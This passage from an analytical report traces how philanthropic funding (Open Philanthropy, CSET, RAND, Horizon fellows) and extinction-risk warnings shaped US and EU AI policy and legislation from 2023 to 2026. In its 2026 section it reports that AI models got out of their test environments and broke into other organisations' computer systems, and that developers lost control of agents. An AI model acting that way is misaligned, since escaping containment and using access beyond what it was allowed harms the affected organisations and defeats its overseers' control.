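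Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert, because Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows. The profiles and Zwetsloot's examples also describe work with no obvious connection to extinction. One fellow helped run the federal programme that sent out free COVID tests, and others studied Russian biotechnology or ways to audit AI tools for fairness. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows disagree about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

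The newspaper's strongest example of a possible effect on legislation is the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones when buying the most advanced chips. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it after hosting a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his office also worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports, but so do senators who have read nothing about superintelligence and want to stay ahead of China. The fellow's presence in the office is therefore only weak evidence of influence, because Banks could easily have introduced the same bill without a fellow. A draft of the bill written by the fellow would be good evidence.

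### Georgetown's centre and the White House

The largest grants went to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding at the time. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported, from records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Benjamin Buchanan, a senior CSET staff member, to help with AI policy. Buchanan later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The newspaper also noted that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, and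 that Anthropic later supported the restrictions.

Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked in the White House, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. The records do not show that Open Philanthropy paid for his work there. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

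The link to Anthropic is weaker still. The company wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 to defend the controls, more than two years after Biden's officials introduced the first of them. That support doesn't show that Anthropic helped create the controls, which many people worried about China's armed forces also supported. Moskovitz did have a financial interest in Anthropic's success, however. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

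CSET probably affected policy less directly. A new administration that wants advice on AI and China has to find people who have studied both, and CSET had paid many people to do so with its $97 million in funding. Without CSET, the administration might have reached the same policy with other advisers, but it would have had fewer to choose from.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

After leaving the White House, Matheny became head of the RAND Corporation. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for him to spend at his discretion. He used $5.5 million to start a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the other $10.5 million to October 2023, the month Biden signed his executive order on AI, which required leading developers to report safety tests to the government.

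RAND contributed to the order. Shortly before Biden signed it, Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial drafts, mainly for the section containing the reporting requirements. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND's purpose was to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions and has said that Matheny had no role in writing the order.

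Cruz gave further evidence in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), writing that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND official Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The match is striking, but Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had been working on it for months. If RAND's staff were already exchanging drafts with the White House, Alstott may have been recommending things he knew officials liked. Only the drafts could show who proposed each provision first.

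The written drafts are still the strongest evidence in this section that a funded organisation changed a government document. Offices often keep some of the usable text they receive from outside, and the reporting rules might have been narrower or vaguer without RAND.

It is harder to show that Open Philanthropy's money affected what RAND wrote. The $10.5 million arrived too late to have paid for much of the drafting, although RAND may have expected it. The earlier $5.5 million could have paid for some of the drafting. Open Philanthropy said it made that gift because Matheny's past work had impressed it. He had run CSET and worked on these subjects in government, so the foundation had good reason to expect RAND to study AI's dangers under him. The foundation has continued to support that work. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later gift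 of $6 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another of $2.5 million in May 2025.

While RAND was advising on the order, Matheny was also one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, a company the order would regulate. He left the trust in December 2023.

### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened a formal inquiry into these connections by writing to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation, and the Commerce and Transportation Departments, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. Biden's order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. By April 2024 the White House said they had finished all the tasks due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people to work on AI. Cruz suspected that staff on loan had done the work, and concluded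 that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside".

The hiring figures do not support that conclusion. Cruz says in his own letter that agencies could also have postponed other projects or given existing staff extra duties. He asked for lists of everyone on loan, which was the right way to find out. But in his letters he does not clearly distinguish between a company and a person who has invested in one. Writing to RAND, he wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and neither company runs the foundation, although it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

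In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. FedScoop reported that he cited a conference the centre had planned to hold in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) adds that the centre's staff had lobbied in Washington, answered government requests for comment and spoken at a Senate forum. It also says that draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI cites the centre several times. Those citations are reasonable evidence that officials read the centre's work, but they don't show whether it changed the guidance.

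Cruz and the critics in Politico's report thought the network served big technology companies, but they did not all agree on how. Some critics feared it would leave those companies with too little regulation. Cruz feared regulation that only large companies could afford, and one of the critics, the computer scientist Deborah Raji, made the same objection to licensing in remarks that The New American reproduces. The grants are consistent with either account, so deciding between them requires looking at what the rules contained.

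### How the community forms its beliefs

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (*First Monday*, 2024) examines why so many of the people involved share a view of AI, something grant records do not explain. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, then at Princeton, began the research in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into effective altruist causes through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had long known the community as close-knit and well placed, and wanted to see how a sudden inflow of money would affect it.

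In this qualitative study, the researchers looked at where members of the community meet, learn and publish, and how each site helps spread or reinforce the community's ideas. The summary from Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, lists four sites: career advice and online forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

In Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed describes the careers website 80,000 Hours. It recommends problems that are important, tractable and neglected, and has a job board where a reader persuaded that AI is such a problem can find work at OpenAI, Anthropic or the British government. People who enter the community through one site soon come across the others, including forums where members publish research without peer review and quickly build on one another's posts. Forecasters attach dates and probabilities to events such as the arrival of AGI, which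 gives researchers and funders a reason to hurry. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems, and funders offer prizes for work on questions they have chosen.

Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas continue to enter public debate from several directions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a July 2026 paper, draws on the study to warn of "epistemic monoculture", in which people who trust one another stop hearing objections from outside.

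Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the community to a small circle of donors, philosophers and bloggers in the 2000s, and describe it as an elite project with relatively little public following. That helps explain why its money went to fellowships and think tanks instead of marches. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers and funders often live, work and socialise in the same few neighbourhoods, where groupthink is easy to mistake for truth. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so taking the foundation's money does not seem to prevent criticism of its circle.

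Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that some joined for companionship more than the doctrine. She did not find a conspiracy, and said the community uses think tanks, polls and grants much as other interest groups always have. Some computer scientists accepted Future Fund money simply as a grant that freed them from teaching for a term.

The study explains how people come to share beliefs and where they go to work afterwards. It was not designed to measure what legislators did as a result, and it did not compare offices that employed members of the community with those that did not. Being close-knit also does not make a community's beliefs wrong, since climate scientists know and cite one another too.

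### Selection and influence

If a foundation pays for a hundred fellows and most of them favour strict controls on AI, it may have changed their minds or picked people who already held that view. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

If Horizon keeps records of its applicants, it could use them and a short questionnaire to separate the views fellows already held from changes the fellowship caused. In an invented example, support for strict controls rises over a year from 60% to 70% among new fellows, and from 60% to 63% among applicants whom the programme narrowly rejected. Events that affected everyone would then explain about three points of the fellows' increase, and the fellowship would explain the other seven. The 60% of fellows who favoured strict controls at the start would have done so without the fellowship.

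Some evidence suggests that funding changes careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 survey in which the foundation's staff asked people to name, without prompting, the four biggest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the staff's team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%. Sixty per cent is high for an open question, but the funder ran the survey, and people who encountered these programmes and went into other work would have been less likely to take part. The survey also asked what influenced people's careers rather than their beliefs. Someone may have worried about AI for years before a student group showed them how to make a career of it.

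Funders can still influence policy through the people they select. If a senator's office has one person who understands AI, it matters a good deal who that person is, even if nobody has ever tried to change their views. The size of the effect depends on who would otherwise have advised the office. An office that would have hired a similar specialist with its own money has gained little except the salary, while one that would have relied on a company's lobbyist has gained a different source of advice. Zwetsloot argues for the programme on the grounds that government lacks expertise of its own. If he is right, the fellows must have some influence, because they could not fill that gap without changing anything.

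The AI policy plan that Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published in May 2024 is a rough test of the fellows' influence. Politico had reported months earlier that three of the four had fellows. Frazier (2024) notes in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that the plan attracted attention mainly for its emphasis on innovation, although it had a section on guarding against risks. If the fellows had controlled the senators' agenda, the plan would probably have looked very different. They may have helped get the section on risks included, but senators hearing regularly from worried scientists could have added it without them.

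### How the sums compare

At least one donor besides Open Philanthropy used this route. Cruz's letter to the science foundation cites 2022 Politico reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was helping to pay for his associates' posts in the White House science office and for dozens of jobs across the administration. The science office was working on algorithmic discrimination, a present harm of the kind that critics accuse Open Philanthropy's network of neglecting, so the same funding method can support quite different views of AI.

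The companies openly spend more. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Even by this critic's figure, the five companies spent almost seven times as much on lobbying. The comparison is rough, because the companies lobbied on taxes, privacy and competition as well as AI. Fellows also work in congressional offices every day, so they don't have to ask for meetings as lobbyists do.

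Election spending is larger still. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

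| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET | $97 million | 2019 to 2021 |
| The five companies' federal lobbying, on all subjects | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND | $16 million | 2023 |
| Good Ventures' support for Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| Coefficient Giving's grants for AI work of all kinds | More than $205 million | From January 2024 to about the end of 2025 |
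| Money raised by Leading the Future | $125 million | 2025 |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million | February 2026 |

Coefficient Giving's total, reported by Transformer, is the largest in the table, but it includes technical research and training as well as policy. The policy money went to more than one side of politics. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation exit grant* records $423,500 for a right-leaning think tank to work on AI safety.

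The foundation also shares the field with more funders than it once did. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada and other countries set up their own institutes. Investors have since put about $268 million into companies that sell safety products. In 2019, a young researcher who wanted to work on AI's dangers in Washington had few places to apply that did not depend on Moskovitz and Tuna. New researchers can now also apply to governments and companies, which have their own interests in what the research finds.

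## What became law: the legislative record from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called in an open letter for every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, but no government did. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

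Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. It proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign but leaves little to compare with later laws.

The table pairs the main warnings and demands since then with the nearest official response. Sharing a row does not mean that a demand caused the response.

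| Date | Warning or event | Demand | Official response | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter on AI laboratories | A six-month pause in training the most powerful systems | No government ordered a pause | No |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority | In October, Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report safety tests | Yes, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
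| November 2023 | Bletchley summit in Britain | International work on the dangers of the most advanced AI | A joint declaration and a British AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 | No |
| 2023 to 2024 | Final negotiations on the EU AI Act | Rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties for models with "systemic risk", which began to apply in August 2025 | Yes, for companies that offer such models in the EU |
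| 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Safety plans, a means of shutting models down, and liability | The governor vetoed the bill | No |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Progress on the safety promises made at Bletchley | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the US and Britain did not sign | No |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | The governor signed the bill | Yes, for developers of the largest models |
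| April to June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at hacking | Government tests before release | Trump's order on voluntary evaluation | Only federal agencies |
| July to August 2026 | Security incidents involving models under test | Hearings with chief executives, and a "kill switch" | Bills, and plans for a Senate inquiry | No |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | Proposals ranging from a select committee to a ban on superintelligence | A White House accord with six companies | No |

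### How fear of losing control entered the law

Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied its main reporting rule to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times a model's parameter count times the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that gives about 3 × 10^23, so the threshold was roughly 300 times higher. As far as anyone outside the laboratories knew, no model had reached the threshold in October 2023, so the rule would apply only to future systems.

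The order's definition of these models also lists "the evasion of human control or oversight" among the dangers they might pose. Fear of cyberattacks or biological weapons, which the definition also covers, could explain the threshold but not this clause, and concern about biased hiring software would explain neither. Since RAND staff had supplied draft text for the reporting section, the clause is fairly good evidence that people who feared a loss of control influenced the order. But companies only had to report their test results, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release.

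Two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Britain opened its summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain the reasons for the law. Because all ten words match, the drafters very probably took the phrase from the declaration.

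The European Parliament had voted for duties on such models in June 2023, before the summit, so the EU's rules did not originate there. The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission can fine companies that break the rules. In June 2026, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Bengio was on the scientific panel the Commission had appointed to support enforcement.

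California's SB 1047 came closest to what campaigners wanted. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if their negligence led to a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

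A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, but it drops the earlier bill's shutdown requirement. Both the EU and California wrote the fear of losing control into binding law, but their laws mostly require companies to test and disclose. None of these laws includes the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023.

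### Most of the rules concern present harms

Most of the EU AI Act has little to do with superintelligence. It bans practices such as social scoring and regulates software that affects people's chances of getting a job, a loan or a place at school. Biden's order set out eight principles, including protecting workers, consumers, privacy and civil rights as well as safety.

American legislators have also favored laws on present harms over laws on extinction risk. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, including some on election deepfakes and sexual images of children. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, but has passed no comparable law on extinction risk. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people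 without their consent, including images made with AI.

This record counts against any claim that legislators ignored present harms because they were preoccupied with extinction. That preoccupation may still have led them to do less about those harms, but this cannot be determined from a list of statutes. People who oppose AI regulation in general have also opposed laws on present harms. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department intervened in a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law.

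### China and economic growth

By early 2025 governments were presenting AI mainly as an opportunity. France called the Paris meeting an "action" summit, and Vance warned in his speech there against excessive regulation. Three days after it ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The subjects they explicitly excluded were present harms, although the new name is often taken as a retreat from worries about catastrophe.

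The change began before Trump took office. In January 2025 Biden signed an order to speed up the construction of data centres. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* (2025), Kamala Harris said that the vision she had set out at the 2023 safety summit required America to remain the global leader in AI. Six months later Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, three of Trump's senior officials, introduced the administration's AI Action Plan as a "roadmap to victory" in the AI race.

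That race has a longer history in Congress than the warnings of 2023. According to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*, Cruz warned in 2016 that ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia could harm national security. Members of both parties now say that America is in a race, but they draw different conclusions:

- Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House energy committee, used it to support a bill that would let the president waive some environmental rules for refineries of critical minerals.
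- Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, used it to argue for more coal.
- Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, used it to argue for tighter limits on selling chips to China.

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition with China is real but that people use the narrative "to unlock" policies that need to be judged on their merits. Even Blake Moore, a Republican who shares the concern, complained that the phrase had become commonplace and asked what strategies lay behind it. Legislators can use the narrative to justify both coal plants and chip controls, so it evidently does not determine what they propose. It does seem to make some measures hard to oppose, since few members of either party will argue that China should win. The narrative was also the basis for the proposed Manhattan Project for AGI, which Congress has not funded.

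Economic growth is the other main alternative to the existential-risk narrative. On 3 March 2026, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes it as a deliberate attempt to move the debate away from doomsday scenarios. Three of the four witnesses came from industry. One of them, from a company that makes AI for radiologists, said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 800,000 Americans a year and that AI was already catching dangerous conditions. This is a serious argument against delay, because a pause would also lead to deaths if AI can prevent many of those errors.

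The title is also indirect evidence that warnings of catastrophe affected what Congress discussed, even among members who wanted to discuss something else. Budd would have had little reason to promise "less hype" if senators had not been hearing many such warnings.

### A roundtable and a voluntary order

Six weeks later, on 16 April, a House oversight subcommittee invited executives and academics to a roundtable on AI and American power. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

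Most of the members' specific worries were more immediate. They asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, pornographic images of real people, the use of AI in the war with Iran and the energy AI consumes. Many were also troubled by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it seemed able to get past the defences of banks and government agencies. Fiction came up only as praise, when Eric Burlison of Missouri compared an automated factory to *Star Trek*.

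Mythos demonstrated what AI could do, and that probably did more to produce the administration's next step than stories about the future or accidents did. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the American AI Safety Institute, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Officials were also drafting an executive order on evaluation.

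Trump called off the signing of that order at the last minute on 21 May. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. The withdrawn draft reportedly allowed 90 days for a voluntary review, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

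Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency decides whether a model's hacking abilities are advanced enough to make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access before releasing the model to other partners, and the two sides can choose trusted organisations to receive it early so they can repair their defences. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval, and it does not mention extinction or loss of control.

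Even so, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the order as a sharp change for an administration that had revoked Biden's on its first day. Transformer reported that the chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director had revived the order over the objections of David Sacks, who had helped introduce the Action Plan. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it a win for the administration's "safety contingent" and feared that it would lead to licensing. People who feared extinction from AI had long wanted governments to test models before release. They got a voluntary version of this testing, probably because officials were worried about hacking.

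### From July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that models had got out of their test environments and broken into other organisations' computer systems.

Two bipartisan House bills appeared on 23 July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed that AI systems have a "kill switch", and the Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose supporters included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require the largest developers to publish information, report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had already included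 audits in a 269-page draft in June, so the idea cannot have come from the July incidents.

On 10 August, 19 members of Congress asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold hearings at which the companies' chief executives would testify under oath. The passages quoted in *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) mention the incidents and the possible loss of millions of jobs, but not extinction. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House had met the leading companies to settle the voluntary testing framework but kept the details private.

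Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, announced his resignation on 8 September and gave up his shares. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Other members proposed a select committee on AI, which some colleagues resisted because it might take work from existing committees.

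Reactions were mixed. One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Some Republicans suspected that the companies' warnings served their business interests. House leaders showed little urgency. The chamber had four working days left before the election and was due to vote on a bill about data centres. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

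In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were negotiating a safety bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would have let the government block releases, given companies a legal duty of care and overridden state AI laws. By 16 September the window for passing anything before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A week later Bernie Sanders and his allies introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is the closest members of Congress have come to the 2023 demand, and it goes further than that demand did.

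Trump responded on 29 September, when he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on controlling advanced models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Vance had read the scenario *AI 2027* the year before but still promoted the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

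That day Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The term Bostrom used in his warnings now also covers ordinary software in federal documents. This is a clear case of a government adopting the vocabulary of the existential-risk narrative without the policies its proponents demand.

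Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that a White House task force began work in October and told laboratories to report incidents. In December the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they will "aim" to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

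*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally backed this version.
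- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of it would take 18 months to come into effect.

None had become law, but California had acted again. In September, Newsom signed one bill to designate independent organisations that assess new models and another to register AI auditors. LaCasse (2026) points out in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047.

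### Stories or events?

In 2023, when there were prominent warnings but few incidents, governments responded with reporting rules and summits. In 2026, amid both warnings and incidents, members of Congress wrote bills that would let officials block a model. Too much else had changed to conclude that the incidents made the difference. The models were far more capable, and Mythos had alarmed officials before the incidents began. An election was approaching, and 80% of respondents in a Quinnipiac poll that March said they were concerned about AI. OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass safety rules.

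The events of 2023 also don't show what warnings do by themselves. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 eight days before the open letter, and an official who tried either one might have become worried without reading any letter. A year with incidents but no warnings would help separate the two causes, but there has not been one.

The incidents had been public for weeks when 19 members, none of them Republicans, signed the August 2026 letter. After Coxon's warning, dozens spoke up within days, including some Republicans, which suggests the warning had an effect beyond that of the incidents. But signing a letter takes more effort than posting online, many members were away from Washington in August, and companies had disclosed further incidents by September. Coxon may also have been believed because of the incidents. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 with a similar warning and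 put his own shares at risk, but Congress did not react in anything like the same way.

Participants' explanations cite both warnings and incidents. People familiar with the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for their bill. This is unusually direct evidence that a warning prompted legislative work, although it comes from anonymous sources, and Republicans had wanted to override state AI laws well before Coxon resigned. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican planning a Senate inquiry, wrote to Altman about the incidents. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, mentions both the week's warnings and developers losing control of AI agents, which he calls "science fiction come to life". He also says he had been hearing about the existential threat for years, yet the MONITOR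 Act came only at the end of 2026, so warnings alone do not seem to have been enough to produce it.

The wording of the bills gives a better clue to what the narrative contributed. A fear of hackers could explain audits, incident reports and even a power to block releases. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. That provision addresses Good's intelligence explosion. An incident in which a model breaks into another company's computers gives no obvious reason to limit how fast AI improves, so the sponsors probably took the idea from people who fear such an explosion.

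In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and in September OpenAI said it would support global standards even if they slowed progress. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers that autumn was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

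## What analyses of speeches, reports and news coverage find

To trace the SAFE AI Act's limits on AI's growth to people who fear an intelligence explosion, one compares a single clause with a single idea. Researchers have made similar comparisons on a larger scale by reading a few texts closely or by counting words and themes across thousands.

Close reading can identify a text's assumptions and omissions, and sometimes the source of its wording. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" from the Center for AI Safety's statement in a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament. The match is good evidence that the statement had reached her or her speechwriters. It is much weaker evidence that the statement influenced the EU AI Act, because the Parliament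 had already voted that June for duties on the most capable models. The results of a close reading also depend on which texts the researcher picks.

Counting mentions of a theme shows how common it is and whether it is spreading, but loses context. Senator Richard Blumenthal has said of AI, "The future is not science fiction or fantasy", a remark collected in *what washington says about agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A search for "science fiction" would count this as a reference to fiction, although Blumenthal was telling people to stop thinking of AI that way. A search of federal documents for "super intelligence" would find a surge after September 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to use the term, regardless of what officials feared. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* calls such work a craft that involves numerous decisions,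 so two careful teams could get different figures from the same speeches.

Neither method can show by itself that a text changed anyone's mind, because a phrase can spread among people who already agreed with it. Both methods can also miss influence, since a private conversation that altered a bill may leave no words to count.

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three groups: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critical scholars who study the harms AI is causing now. They chose one manifesto-like text for each group. The accelerationist text is by the investor Marc Andreessen. The other two come from prominent organisations: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, and Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

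| | MIRI, *The Problem* | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments act | Technology and growth bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
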